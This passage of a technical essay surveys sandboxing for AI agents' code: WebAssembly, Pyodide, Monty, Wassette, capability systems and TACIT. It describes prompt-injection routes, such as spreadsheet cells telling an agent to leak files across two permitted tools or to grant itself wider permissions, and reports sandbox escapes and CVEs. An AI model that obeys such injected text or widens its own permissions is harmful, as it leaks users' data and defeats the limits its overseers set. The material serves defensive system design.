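This flexibility is convenient for a Java-based agent, which could load a class that the model has just written, and Java would verify the class first. But the new class would run in the same virtual machine as the agent, with the problems of shared objects and incomplete cleanup that the J-Kernel's developers tried to solve.

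eBPF lets users add small programs to the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record system events. These programs share the kernel's memory, so their safety depends on the kernel's verifier, which checks them when they are loaded. eBPF bytecode does not declare the types of its values, so the verifier reconstructs them by simulating the paths that execution could take. It records whether each register holds a number or a pointer and what range of values the register could hold.

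Before an eBPF program reads from a 64-byte block at a computed index, it must ensure that the index is in range, usually by comparing it with the limit. If this check is missing, the kernel refuses to load the program. Java would accept an equivalent program and raise an error only if an index turned out to be too large.

The eBPF verifier must also prove that a program ends, which Java and Singularity do not check. It once rejected all loops and now accepts those it can prove are bounded. It rejects a program if it would have to examine more than a million instructions to check it, and it limits the program to 512 bytes of stack. These limits suit a packet filter, but a general spreadsheet reader, which has to handle nested structures and files of unpredictable size, would be very hard to write within them.

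A WebAssembly program, called a module, keeps its data in a linear memory, a continuous array of bytes. Every instruction that reads or writes this data uses a position in the array instead of a machine address. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (Seidler, Krause and Ulbrich, 2025) explains that the type system prevents access below the start of the array, while the runtime enforces the upper limit. The module therefore cannot compute a position that refers to the agent's memory outside the array.

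Validation also confines the module's control flow. The runtime keeps the list of active function calls outside linear memory, so the module cannot overwrite it to change where a function returns. The module refers to functions by their number in a table, not by their address. It has no instruction for making system calls, and the only outside functions it can call are those the host program supplies. Seidler and colleagues note that the host must keep those functions safe. A supplied function that copied data to the wrong place could break the isolation even if the module was valid.

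These checks do not make the code inside a module memory-safe. The types that WebAssembly's validator checks are mostly numeric. When a compiler translates a C program to WebAssembly, pointers become integer positions in linear memory, and the boundaries between arrays disappear. If the spreadsheet plugin's decompression library overruns a buffer, it can overwrite the plugin's other data without leaving linear memory. The overrun might corrupt the summary or change the name of the file that the plugin is about to request, but it could not directly reach a password that the agent keeps outside that memory.

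WebAssembly's protection is therefore closer to software fault isolation than to Singularity's type safety. However, many WebAssembly runtimes on 64-bit machines still use hardware protection. They reserve a large range of unmapped addresses after the linear memory, so the memory management unit catches accesses past the end and the runtime does not have to check each access in software.

### Plugins and programs written during a task

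A plugin that exists before the task can go through installation once, and the system can reuse the compiled result every time the agent calls it. An update counts as a new installation. Hunt and colleagues ran a web server's plugin this way, as a sealed process, so the published work directly supports this case, at least for plugins written in a language that compiles to verifiable bytecode.

Hunt and colleagues' rule for generated code is the closest guidance for a program that the model writes during a task. To run such code, a process must put it into a separate program image, start that image as a new process and communicate with it over a channel. Hunt and colleagues had just-in-time compilers and text-search patterns in mind. Applying the rule to AI agents is an inference, but a straightforward one, since the agent is a running process and the model's program is new code.

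Each program would then count as a new installation. The system would compile the model's source code to bytecode, verify it, translate it into machine code and start it in its own software-isolated process. If the program failed a check, the agent could return the error to the model and ask for a corrected version. The model would have to write in a language that the verifier can check, as some experimental agents already require.

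An agent of the kind that Wang and Zheng describe might install a new program dozens of times a minute, a pace that Singularity's designers did not plan for. Spear and colleagues accept slower installation because installation is rare and a faulty one does great harm. Starting a process would be fast enough, since Hunt and colleagues measured it at about 388,000 processor cycles, roughly a fifth of a millisecond on their machine. Verifying the whole program, including its libraries, and compiling it with optimizations would probably take much longer.

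The agent could skip compilation and use an interpreter, which carries out bytecode instructions one by one. For WebAssembly on small embedded processors, Seidler and colleagues cite slowdowns of more than ten times for typical interpreters, compared with as little as 1.14 times for code compiled in advance. A short program that runs once might still finish sooner in an interpreter because it would not have to wait for the compiler, but a long calculation would justify the time spent compiling.

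In Singularity, a program's author supplies its manifest, and the installer compares it with the system's policy. When an agent writes the program, the author is a model that may be following instructions hidden in a spreadsheet. If the model could approve its own manifest, it could follow those instructions and add a network channel to it. The agent's runtime or its user would therefore have to set the limits before the model writes the program, and the installer could reject any program that exceeds them.

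A checker that examines a program before it runs cannot determine what code some operations will bring in or call. In Python and JavaScript, `eval` runs text as code. A dynamic import loads a library whose name the program may have only just computed, and run-time reflection can select a method in the same way. Singularity would have to reject a program that uses these operations, or treat each new piece of code as another installation.

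A sealed process can still run code written during a task if it contains an interpreter, and Hunt and colleagues note that it can contain one for any language. If the interpreter is written in a safe language, it can pass verification once and then read each script as data. A call to `eval` gives it more data to read but adds no machine code to the process, so the script still cannot reach another process's memory.

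If an interpreter ran the script, the checks would cover the interpreter and not the script, so they could not show beforehand that a particular script avoids the network. Any script could use whatever connections the interpreter's process has. To restrict a script, the agent would have to start a separate interpreter for it with only the channels it needs. The standard Python interpreter would not qualify, because it is written in C.

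## Native libraries and external programs

Agents run native code beyond the standard Python interpreter, because their tools also call C libraries and start other programs. This makes it hard for an agent to meet the second condition, that the check covers all the code that runs.

### Where the guarantee ends

Checked code cannot reach memory outside its own because the checker accounts for every way the code can get a reference. A foreign-function call, in which a program calls a function written in another language such as C, removes this guarantee. The checker has only the C function's declaration, which gives its name and the types of its arguments and result. The call is safe only if the machine code matches the declaration and changes nothing else in memory, which the checker cannot verify from the declaration.

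Without a hardware barrier, a faulty C function can overwrite any address in the shared address space. It can also undo the protection of verified code. For example, array-bounds tests rely on a length that the runtime keeps in memory, usually next to the array's contents. If C code overwrites that length with a larger one, the tests still run but let the program read past the end of the array.

A modern spreadsheet file is a compressed archive containing XML, a text format for structured data, so the spreadsheet plugin needs an XML parser as well as a decompression library. Python's standard XML modules use Expat, a parser written in C. Even if the plugin's author is honest and the plugin's own code is fully checked, an attacker who writes a malicious spreadsheet could gain access to the agent's memory through a bug in Expat, because Expat reads the attacker's bytes directly.

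Even a program that calls no library depends on the native code in its language's runtime. A bug in the C code behind the sorting or text-search functions of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, can corrupt memory just as a bug in Expat can, although Aiken and colleagues count Python among the safe languages. CPython also includes `ctypes`, which lets a script call C functions directly.

The plugin might instead start a separate program, such as a file converter. On an ordinary operating system, the converter gets its own address space and cannot overwrite the plugin's memory. However, it usually runs with all the user's permissions, and verifying the plugin does not check what the converter does. A plugin with no networking code could therefore start a program that sends files over the network.

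Agents have good reasons to run Python despite all this. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* gives the example of a text-only model that produces charts by writing Python for the plotting library Plotly. But many Python packages have a compiled core, including some with no obvious need for one. The data-validation library Pydantic, for example, has had a core written in Rust since version 2, and its developer distributes that core already compiled so that users don't need Rust's build tools. Although Rust is mostly a safe language, users receive the core as native code.

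### Refusing native code, or putting it behind hardware

Singularity avoided the problem by accepting untrusted programs only as type-safe bytecode, whatever language they were written in. Aiken and colleagues mention that IronPython, a version of Python for .NET, could run on Singularity. The system could have run a plugin's Python code this way, but not a C library like Expat.

They also suggest a way to admit such a library. Singularity supported protection domains, which are hardware-enforced address spaces that normally hold one or more software-isolated processes. In principle, a domain could instead hold a single process of unverifiable C++ code, though they write that they "have not explored this possibility". The spreadsheet plugin could then send its file to an Expat process in a separate domain and receive the cells in reply. The plugin's code would not need to change, because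 channels behave the same way across domains, except that the system copies the data instead of passing a pointer. The domain would have to run at user level, since native code at kernel level could rewrite the page tables.

That design is sensible for a plugin, but it confines the native library with the hardware memory protection that Singularity's processes were meant to do without.

### Confining one library

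Later projects recompile the C code, usually to WebAssembly, so that software can confine it. WebAssembly's validation and runtime limits keep a module inside its own linear memory.

Firefox isolates individual libraries this way with a framework called RLBox. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) describes the process. The Clang compiler, which already builds Firefox, translates the library from C to WebAssembly. A tool called wasm2c then translates the WebAssembly back into C, and Clang compiles the result with the rest of the browser. The new C code does the same work as the original, but it addresses memory by position within the library's own block. Mozilla's prototype had used a second code generator to compile the WebAssembly straight to machine code, and translating back to C let the team drop that generator.

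Confining the library's memory accesses is not enough, because Firefox still uses the library's results. If a corrupted parser returns a false length and Firefox relies on it, the bug affects Firefox too. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, a talk by RLBox's developers, points out that programmers easily make mistakes when they add checks on these results by hand. RLBox therefore gives every value from the library a "tainted" type, and the C++ compiler rejects code that uses such a value without first checking it. This static type checking applies to the trusted program, not the untrusted library. The compiler can force a programmer to write a check, but it can't determine whether the check is good enough. For example, the spreadsheet plugin could verify that a cell count is plausible, but it could hardly verify that the cells hold the right numbers without parsing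 the file again.

According to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, Firefox confines six libraries, which handle fonts, audio, spelling dictionaries and XML. One of them is Expat, the plugin's parser, so it has already run this way in a widely used product. Confinement is the default on little-endian processors, which include nearly all current PCs and phones. On big-endian processors, or if a developer opts out, the build contains the ordinary native library with no isolation. Mozilla warns that automated tests do not cover that configuration and that code that is correct with the sandbox may be wrong without it.

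RLBox suits a developer who knows which libraries a program uses and can adapt every call to them. That is realistic for a plugin with one parser, but much less so for a program a model has just written, which may import any of thousands of packages.

### Confining the whole interpreter

Pyodide, a port of CPython to WebAssembly, moves the isolation boundary outwards so that the interpreter, its compiled extensions and the script all run inside one module. It supports any pure-Python package with a standard installation file on PyPI, Python's public package index. Packages with compiled parts need a special build, and Best of JS, a directory of JavaScript projects, lists NumPy, pandas and SciPy among those that have one.

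Until 2026, Pyodide's maintainers had to build and host these packages themselves, more than 300 of them. Package authors can now publish their own builds on PyPI. *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* (Willison, 2026) reports that 28 packages did so as of June 2026, including Pydantic's Rust core. Coverage is therefore good for common data analysis but uncertain for other uses.

Some programs will not run even if all their packages are available. *PEP 776* (Chatham, 2025), the Python project's document on this platform, explains that a program cannot copy itself into a new process. Scripts can import the modules for threads, multiple processes and network sockets, but the modules don't work. Cloudflare, which runs customers' Python code on Pyodide, reports that Pyodide passes most of CPython's test suite but has the same gaps in threading and multiprocessing.

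How well Pyodide protects the host depends on the JavaScript around it. Chatham describes a build as a compiled WebAssembly file and a JavaScript file that starts it and implements its system calls, including file access. The JavaScript file runs outside the WebAssembly sandbox. Browsers confine JavaScript, which is why NVIDIA recommends running the model's code in the user's browser instead of on a server. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, the JavaScript program normally has all the rights of the user who started it. Pyodide's command-line version for Node.js makes the whole host file system available to Python so that ordinary package installation works.

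The spreadsheet program Grist uses Python as its formula language and offered Pyodide on Node.js as one way to isolate formulas in untrusted files. NVD's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". A malicious spreadsheet could therefore start any program on the server. Grist's developers fixed this by running Pyodide in Deno, a JavaScript runtime that grants access to files and the network only by explicit permission. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that researchers found the same kind of weakness in seven products, including several for AI agents, that had all relied on restrictions inside Python.

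In these failures, the host had supplied functions that gave access outside the WebAssembly module, and the code inside could call them. The failures don't mean that the module's memory boundary broke, but for an agent's developer the result is just as bad.

MicroPython, a small Python interpreter for microcontrollers, has fewer parts that can fail. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, wanted to isolate plugins that run with full privileges in his own Python projects, and found that Pyodide did not support use from server-side Python. He describes a 362-kilobyte build of MicroPython that runs in wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime that needs no JavaScript. The host can cap the module's memory and the number of operations it executes, and it chooses which functions the script may call. However, scripts get only a small part of the standard library and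 cannot load extensions compiled for CPython, so they cannot use pandas. Willison calls the package an alpha and recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk. He challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox and it had not succeeded, which is mildly reassuring but tests only one attacker.

### Memory bugs inside the module

A coding agent wrote the 78 lines of C that connect Willison's interpreter to the host. Willison is not a C programmer, but he accepts the risk because he thinks the worst a fatal flaw could do is make the WebAssembly execution fail with an exception. That is a fair account of the danger to the host's memory, but a flaw could also let the module keep running and return a wrong answer.

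Corrias, Pisu and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications*, tested how far such corruption can spread. They wrote small web services in which JavaScript passed user input to a WebAssembly module compiled from C, and deliberately put memory bugs in the modules. C programs compiled to WebAssembly lack some common defences of native programs, such as random placement of data in memory and markers that reveal when a function has overrun its stack space.

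In one service, the module looked up records in a database. Its queries kept the user's input separate from the command, which is the standard protection against input that alters a query. This protection did not help because a buffer overflow overwrote the command before the module ran it. The overflow stayed within the module's own linear memory, so the WebAssembly runtime did not stop it.

In another service, the JavaScript program inserted a random value generated by the module into a web page template. An attacker used a memory bug to replace the value with code, which the template engine then ran on the server. Because the JavaScript program did not check the module's output, the attacker escaped the module without breaking WebAssembly's memory isolation.

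Corrias and colleagues used programs they built to be vulnerable, so their results show which attacks are possible but not how common they are. Several attacks were unreliable. Modules often crashed before an attack could succeed, and exploiting one kind of bug never worked against the text-search service. Stack buffer overflows were the most reliable.

How much damage a bug in Expat can do to the spreadsheet plugin depends on where the boundary lies. If the whole plugin runs in Pyodide, the bug can corrupt anything in the module, including the Python objects that hold the summary and the results from other files. If the boundary surrounds Expat alone, the bug can directly corrupt only the parser's data, though false cell values would still reach the plugin. An attacker who writes the spreadsheet can already put misleading text in a cell. A memory bug also lets the attacker change what the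 plugin reports about cells that someone else wrote, or get past a filter the plugin applies to its own output.

Corrias and colleagues recommend that the host treat every value from the module as untrusted and let the module call as few host functions as possible. They also recommend compiler options that detect overruns inside the module, though these slow it somewhat. An agent's developer could also use a fresh module for each file, so that one malicious spreadsheet cannot affect how the plugin reads the next.

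### A Python interpreter without C

Monty, also from Pydantic, avoids C altogether. It is a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust and designed for programs that models write. Pydantic's *Security Model* states that nothing in the sandbox can call native code. A script cannot open a file or start a program by itself, because the interpreter has no operation for either. The script can only pause and send a request to the host, which can carry it out or refuse.

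This approach reduces compatibility. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists simple classes, pattern matching and modules such as `csv`, `json` and `re` among the supported features. Third-party packages and generator functions are not supported, and Pydantic deliberately leaves out `ctypes`, `subprocess` and `threading` because they would breach the sandbox. Willison, who tried an early version for *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (2026), thinks a small subset doesn't handicap a model much, because the model can read the error message and rewrite its program. That works when a missing feature has a substitute, but a model can't reproduce NumPy by rewriting a short script.

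Monty could run the spreadsheet plugin on a plain CSV file. A modern spreadsheet file is harder to read because Monty includes neither a decompression module nor an XML parser. The developer could supply a host function that opens the file and returns its cells. Pydantic warns that such functions run with the full authority of the host process. If this one used Expat, that C parser would again run in the agent's memory.

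Monty's own code has unchecked parts too. Rust lets programmers mark sections as `unsafe`, where they, not the compiler, must ensure that memory use is valid. In 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty, and someone did in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) traces the escape to two faults: the garbage collector could free an object that was still in use, and a section of unsafe code relied on that never happening. Together they let an attacker run code outside the sandbox and read a secret. Hewitt believes that without the unsafe code, the garbage collector's fault would almost certainly have caused only crashes or wrong results.

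Pydantic has fixed the fault and audited the remaining unsafe sections, but Monty's Python and native JavaScript packages still run every session in a separate worker process. The worker starts with none of the host's environment variables, so secrets stored there never enter its memory, and the host treats every message from it as untrusted. By default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before the system replaces it, and Pydantic advises a limit of one when users don't trust each other. Developers can embed the Rust version in their own process, but its page on docs.rs, the Rust documentation site, still described the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time" in August 2026.

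Monty is fast even though it uses a separate process. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 0.8 milliseconds to get a new sandbox and run one addition, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container and 2,700 for Pyodide in Deno. The comparison favours Monty because it takes a worker from an existing pool, while the others start from nothing. But an agent can keep such a pool, and at that speed it could start a new session for every snippet the model writes.

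### Programs that the tool starts

None of these projects can make an existing native program safe to start. Pyodide cannot create a new process, and Monty has no operation for starting one. A developer can recompile some programs to WebAssembly if the source code is available, but a program that relies on threads or starts other programs may not work in WebAssembly.

The spreadsheet plugin can do without external programs, since a library can do what a converter does. Coding agents have more difficulty avoiding them. Wang and Zheng found package installs and test runs among the steps of a single task, and these typically start programs that the agent didn't write, which then start others. A host function could run the commands for the script, but each command would then be an ordinary native process, and only the operating system's isolation would limit what it could access.

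## What checked code is still permitted to do

If the spreadsheet plugin has permission to write to the user's spreadsheet, it can erase the file's entire contents by sending a request to the file server. It can do this even when the checks cover every part of the plugin, including its parser, and the plugin cannot access any of the agent's memory. Isolation limits only what code can access directly, so limiting what other programs do on its behalf depends on the third condition, that code can do only what its permissions allow.

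### Capabilities and ambient authority

On most operating systems, a program runs with all the rights of the user who started it, which security engineers call ambient authority. When the plugin opens a file, it supplies only a name, and the kernel checks whether the user may read that file. Users may read their own tax returns and login keys, so the plugin may too, although it needs only one spreadsheet. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, the documentation for a program that runs agents' tools, makes the same criticism of current MCP servers, which run with the privileges of their host process.

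A capability is an unforgeable value that identifies a resource and gives whoever holds it permission to use that resource. A file name only identifies a file, so the system has to determine permission from something else, usually the user's identity. If the agent gives the plugin only a capability to read one spreadsheet, the plugin has no way to request any other file.

A Unix program can open a file and pass the open file to another program, which is similar to passing a capability. But this doesn't confine the receiver, which can still open other files by name with the user's rights. Capabilities restrict a program only if it has no such ambient authority.

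Capabilities must be unforgeable. A safe language ensures this with almost no extra mechanism, because a program cannot construct a reference it was not given. An ordinary object reference can therefore serve as a capability. Systems with hardware isolation can also make capabilities unforgeable by keeping them in the kernel and giving programs only numbers that select them. Language-based isolation is thus a convenient basis for capabilities, but an agent platform could use capabilities without it.

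### Channel endpoints as permissions

By default, a software-isolated process (SIP) in Singularity can only manipulate its own state and start and stop child processes, according to Hunt and Larus. The kernel offers programs 192 functions, which they expect will shock students of other small kernels as a large number, but these functions don't open files or send network packets. Separate processes provide those services, and the plugin can reach them only over channels.

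Each channel has two endpoints, and each endpoint is a capability. The plugin can use the file system only if another process has given it an endpoint to the file system. It may have that endpoint from the start, through the configuration in its manifest, or receive it later in a message. A message can carry an endpoint only if the channel's contract declares the transfer, so the plugin cannot gain a permission through an undeclared route.

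A tool can therefore work out from a program's code which permissions the program could ever use. Hunt and Larus give the example of an application plug-in that contains no code using the contract for network channels. Static analysis can show that this plug-in cannot launch a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. This holds for every possible run, including those in which an attacker supplies the spreadsheet, and testing could not establish that. It holds only if the plug-in is sealed, because an unsealed plug-in could load network code later.

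A plugin with no network code can still pass data to the agent, which can send it over its own network connection. The check also detects only whether network code is present. A plugin that fetches exchange rates needs such code, and finding it doesn't show which servers the plugin will contact.

An endpoint to the file system is similarly coarse, so the file server still has to decide which files the plugin may open. To support this, Singularity's kernel associates every channel with a principal, a name for whoever is making the request. Unlike in most systems, the principal is the application rather than the user, and users appear only as roles that an application can take on. The name can also include the chain of programs that started the application or gave it its authority. The file server might receive a request from "the spreadsheet plugin, started by the agent, started by the login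 program in the role of Alice", and it compares that text with patterns in its access rules. The rules could let the agent read Alice's whole home directory but let the plugin it started for her read only one folder.

Singularity combines capabilities with a more traditional list of who may do what. A plugin needs an endpoint to make a request, and whether the request is granted then depends on the plugin's name, which comes from its manifest and includes its publisher's name and signature. This suits an installed plugin, but a program that the model has just written has no publisher, and its name could identify little more than the agent that started it.

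### Wassette

In August 2025 Microsoft announced Wassette, an MCP server that applies some of these ideas to agents by running tools as WebAssembly components on the Wasmtime runtime. A component is a WebAssembly program with a typed interface, which its developer describes in a small language called WIT. The interface might be, for example, a function that takes a string and returns either another string or an error message. Wassette translates that description into an MCP tool, so any agent that supports MCP can call the component. The types describe only the data that passes into and out of the component.

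A newly loaded component cannot use files, the network or environment variables (settings that often contain passwords) until the user grants access to particular paths, hosts or variables. Wassette records these grants in a policy file for that component. For the spreadsheet plugin, the policy could grant only read access to one file. If the plugin tried to open another file or contact a server, the runtime would refuse and return an error. Microsoft gives the example of a grammar plugin that cannot send a server's login keys to a stranger.

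Wassette and Singularity both give code no access by default, so someone must grant each permission. Microsoft calls Wassette's security "capability-based", although users manage permissions as entries in a policy file. In Singularity, a program holds an endpoint as a value and can pass it to another program. Wassette's policies can name individual hosts and folders, whereas Singularity leaves that detail to each service.

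Hunt and Larus's static test would work fairly well for components, because a component has to declare the outside functions it uses. In Microsoft's example of a web client written in Rust, the interface file imports the standard functions for outgoing HTTP requests. A component that imports no networking functions cannot make a network connection, whatever its code does, and a checker could confirm this by reading the component's declarations. The test may be less informative for a component written in Python or JavaScript, because the language's runtime can import functions that the component's code never uses.

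To use Wassette, developers must rewrite existing MCP servers as components. Microsoft calls this "a significant paradigm shift" and says it is exploring AI tools that could do the porting. According to GitPedia's *Wassette*, an automatic copy of the project's page from June 2026, the latest release was version 0.4.0 of February 2026, and the developers still warned that Wassette was not ready for production. The documentation describes Wassette as actively developed and used by Microsoft, but advises users to test it thoroughly and review whether its security model fits their needs.

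### A private file and a network connection

A plugin that can read a private file and contact a server can send the file to that server, even if each permission is reasonable on its own. The read and the send are both permitted calls, so neither the runtime nor the file server detects a problem.

One sample policy in Microsoft's documentation gives a component read and write access to a whole workspace and network access to `api.openai.com`, so the component could send any file in the workspace to that host. The same documentation describes a web-fetching tool that may contact only a weather service, and says that even if someone compromises the tool, it cannot steal data from the user's file system. This is true of a tool with no file access, but it would not be true of the component in the sample policy.

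Restricting which hosts a tool can contact helps, since the attacker has to receive the data somehow. A service that only publishes weather forecasts is of little use to an attacker, although its operator would see whatever the tool sent. But many agents need services that store data for millions of customers, and the attacker may be one of them. A list of allowed hosts that lets the tool reach the user's account on such a service also lets it reach the attacker's.

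A better design splits the permissions between two plugins, one that reads the spreadsheet but has no network connection and another that fetches web pages but has no access to files. In Singularity, each would run in its own SIP with no channel between them, and in Wassette, each would have its own policy. Neither plugin can leak the spreadsheet by itself, even if its author is malicious.

But the agent calls both plugins, so it can pass the spreadsheet's contents from the first to the second as arguments. If a cell contains a hidden instruction to do so, the model may follow it. Microsoft recommends that users audit their permissions regularly with a short script that prints each component's policy. Both policies would look sensible in that output, and a reader would notice the danger only by considering what the agent can do with the two tools together. To prevent this leak, the system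 has to track data as well as permissions. Some experimental agents do this with types that record where each value came from.

### The confused deputy

Permissions can also fail when a program that has no dangerous ones can send requests to a program that does. Suppose the spreadsheet plugin has no access to files but can ask an export service to save its summary under any name the plugin chooses, and that service can write anywhere in the user's home directory. If the plugin chooses the name of the user's password database, the file server accepts the request because the service has the right to write to that file, and the summary overwrites the passwords.

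The export service is a confused deputy, a program that a caller with less authority can induce to misuse its own. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that could write to a protected directory to record usage statistics. A user told it to write its debugging output to a file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

None of the checks on code would prevent the plugin's trick, because the plugin sends a correctly typed message when the contract allows one, and the export service contains no memory error. The problem is that the file name identifies the file to write to but doesn't show that the plugin may write there. With capabilities, the plugin would instead have to send an endpoint for the destination file, and the service would write through that endpoint. The plugin has no endpoint for the password database, so it could not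 make the request.

Singularity permits this design, because messages can carry endpoints, but it doesn't force programmers to use it. The chain of names in a principal offers a second defence. If the chain shows that the export service is acting for the plugin, the file server can apply the plugin's narrower rights. But an export service that was already running would normally make requests under its own name. Hunt and Larus mention that a program can delegate its authority to an existing process over a channel, so the plugin could delegate its authority to the export service. The programmer would still have to make the service use that authority for the plugin's files.

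An AI agent is a deputy that is unusually easy to confuse. It has most of the user's rights, and it takes requests as text from the user, from plugins and from any file they read. Text carries no authority of its own, so when a summary contains "now email this to the following address", the agent has nothing like an endpoint to show that the request came from someone entitled to make it.

Wassette can let the agent change permissions. Microsoft recommends granting them by asking the agent in plain language, and Wassette gives the model tools that grant access to files, hosts and environment variables. An attacker could request the same grants through an injected instruction. In Microsoft's demonstration, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot asks the user before it loads a component and again before the component may contact a new domain, but this safeguard depends on the user paying attention.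 Microsoft's announcement also tells users that agents sometimes need a reminder such as "please fix the permission errors", which amounts to asking the agent to widen the permissions until the task works.

Administrators can take this power away. Microsoft's *Releases* lists an option, added in version 0.3.4, that turns off all the built-in tools, including those that grant permissions and load components. The administrator then sets permissions from the command line. The same release added guidance that agents should use the granting tools instead of editing policy files directly. An agent with its own file access or shell could presumably edit those files anyway, so the policy has to be stored where the agent cannot write.

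### Loops and memory

Type safety also doesn't limit how much memory or processor time a program uses. Willison gives a one-line example in Python, a loop that adds text to a string forever. Every step is legal, and the garbage collector cannot free the string because the program is still using it. The loop would occupy the processor and then use up the agent's memory if it ran inside the agent's process. Linux's eBPF verifier would reject such a loop before it runs, but most systems accept it and limit the program's resource use at runtime.

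Singularity handles endless loops with preemption, much as Linux and Windows do. A hardware timer regularly interrupts the running thread, and the kernel chooses another. Hunt and Larus describe a scheduler with two queues. The first holds threads that have just become ready, typically because a message arrived, and the second holds threads that the timer interrupted. The scheduler takes threads from the first queue before the second. A plugin stuck in a loop goes to the back of the second queue each time its turn ends, so the agent can still run and can stop the plugin. However, the queues hold threads, so a plugin with a hundred looping threads would take a hundred places.

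Each SIP has to ask the kernel for new memory pages. Hunt and Larus call this control over pages a "nexus for coordinating resource allocation", and it is the natural place to enforce a quota for each process.

WebAssembly needs more help with loops. A host program usually calls a function in a module as it would call one of its own, and gets control back when the function returns. The operating system's timer will let other processes run in the meantime, but it won't return control to the part of the agent that made the call. Wasmtime can therefore add checks to the module's compiled code that stop it partway. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two versions:

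- **Fuel.** The host gives the module a budget, such as 10,000 units, and the module uses it up as it executes instructions. The same program with the same inputs and budget normally stops at exactly the same point, which makes failures easy to reproduce. Counting slows the program more than the alternative does.
- **Epochs.** The host advances a counter at intervals, for example once a second, and the module stops when the counter reaches a deadline. This costs around 10% in speed. The stopping point depends on elapsed time, so a program that finishes on one run may not finish on the next.

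In both cases the host has to switch the mechanism on, and it decides whether to end the program or pause it and perhaps resume it later. Because the checks are in the module's code, they cannot interrupt a host function that the module has called, such as one waiting for a slow server. That function needs its own time limit.

Wasmtime can also cap a module's memory. According to Wasmtime's *Trait ResourceLimiter*, the runtime calls the host whenever a module tries to enlarge its linear memory, and the host can allow the request, refuse it or stop the module. The cap covers only memory that the module allocates, not memory that Wasmtime uses for its own records or that the host's functions allocate while serving the module.

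A vulnerability disclosed in February 2026 shows why that gap matters. Wasmtime's standard functions for files, networking and similar services did not properly limit how much a module could make the host allocate. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) lists possible effects that include unlimited use of the host's memory and a crash of the host process. The module can cause that crash without breaking its isolation, because it never reads or writes outside its linear memory. An ordinary process could also exhaust a machine's memory if nobody limited it, but a crash inside that process would not crash other processes.

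The developers fixed the flaw on the day they disclosed it, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) warns that the fixed versions do not prevent the problem by default, because stricter defaults might break existing programs. The host's developer has to set the limits. Wassette 0.4.0 came out twenty days before the disclosure and uses Wasmtime 38.0.4, which is in the range that Wiz's *CVE-2026-27204* lists as affected. A malicious tool could probably crash that release of Wassette and every other tool it was running, unless Wassette's own settings prevent it. The agent would normally survive, since Wassette runs as a separate process.

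Since version 0.3.0, Wassette has let users limit each component's memory with a command that takes a size, such as 512 megabytes. One page of its documentation still lists this as a future capability. The permission guide includes no equivalent setting for processor time.

Pydantic's Monty interpreter limits time and memory at two levels. The interpreter checks its own use of both as it runs, so an ordinary program that exceeds a limit gets a readable error. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* states that these checks "are not the safety boundary". A program can get past them, for instance with a single operation that produces an unexpectedly large result. The firm limits are a memory ceiling on the whole worker process and time limits that the host enforces from outside. If a program reaches them, the agent loses only one worker.

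## Experiments with agents whose code must type-check

To stop an agent from leaking data by combining two permitted calls, a system needs information-flow control, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it. TACIT, ELBA and LACUNA, three research systems from 2026, use a type checker to help enforce such restrictions. In each, the model writes its actions as programs in a safe language, and a program runs only if the compiler accepts it.

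### Permissions recorded in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, an MCP server that runs Scala code for agents. Existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. The agent submits a short Scala program, or snippet, instead of calling tools one at a time. If the compiler accepts the snippet, TACIT runs it and returns the output. Otherwise the agent gets the compiler's error messages and can try again. A snippet can reach files, the network and other programs only through a library that TACIT supplies.

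That library grants permissions as capabilities, and Scala can record in a value's type which capabilities the value can use, a feature called capture checking. A function that takes some text and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it holds and `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. A function of type `String -> Unit` holds no capabilities. It is pure, meaning it cannot write to a file, contact a server or print anything. The compiler works out these lists from the code and rejects a program that uses a capability its types don't declare.

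To use files, a snippet names a folder and supplies a block of code, and the library creates a file capability valid only inside that block. If the block returns a function that would use the capability to read a file later, the compiler rejects the snippet, because the function's type lists the capability and the type of the block's result isn't allowed to. The compiler can't determine from types whether a path lies inside the folder, so the library checks each path at run time. Network access and external commands work the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands in place of the folder.

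Files in folders designated as secret have a further layer of protection. When a snippet reads one, it receives the contents in a wrapper type called `Classified` and cannot take them out. It can apply a function to the contents with an operation called `map`, but `map` accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. A snippet can therefore count the rows of a secret spreadsheet without revealing the count to the agent.

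Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat this. A type cast could relabel a file-writing function as a pure one, much as an integer-to-pointer cast would defeat Singularity's memory checks. Reflection could reach parts of an object that the checker never examined. TACIT therefore compiles every snippet in safe mode, a subset of the language that bans unchecked casts, run-time reflection and annotations that switch off checks. Safe mode also bans library functions that are not safe. Scala's documentation recommends it for code that agents generate.

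An exception's message could carry a secret, but safe mode can't ban exceptions because even a division by zero raises one. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any others.

### One snippet that compiles and one that doesn't

Suppose the user wants a summary of a salary spreadsheet that the cloud model running the agent must not see. With TACIT's library, the agent could submit this:

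```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val sheet = readClassified("/data/secret/salaries.csv")
  chat(sheet.map(text => s"Summarize this table: $text"))
}
println(summary)
```

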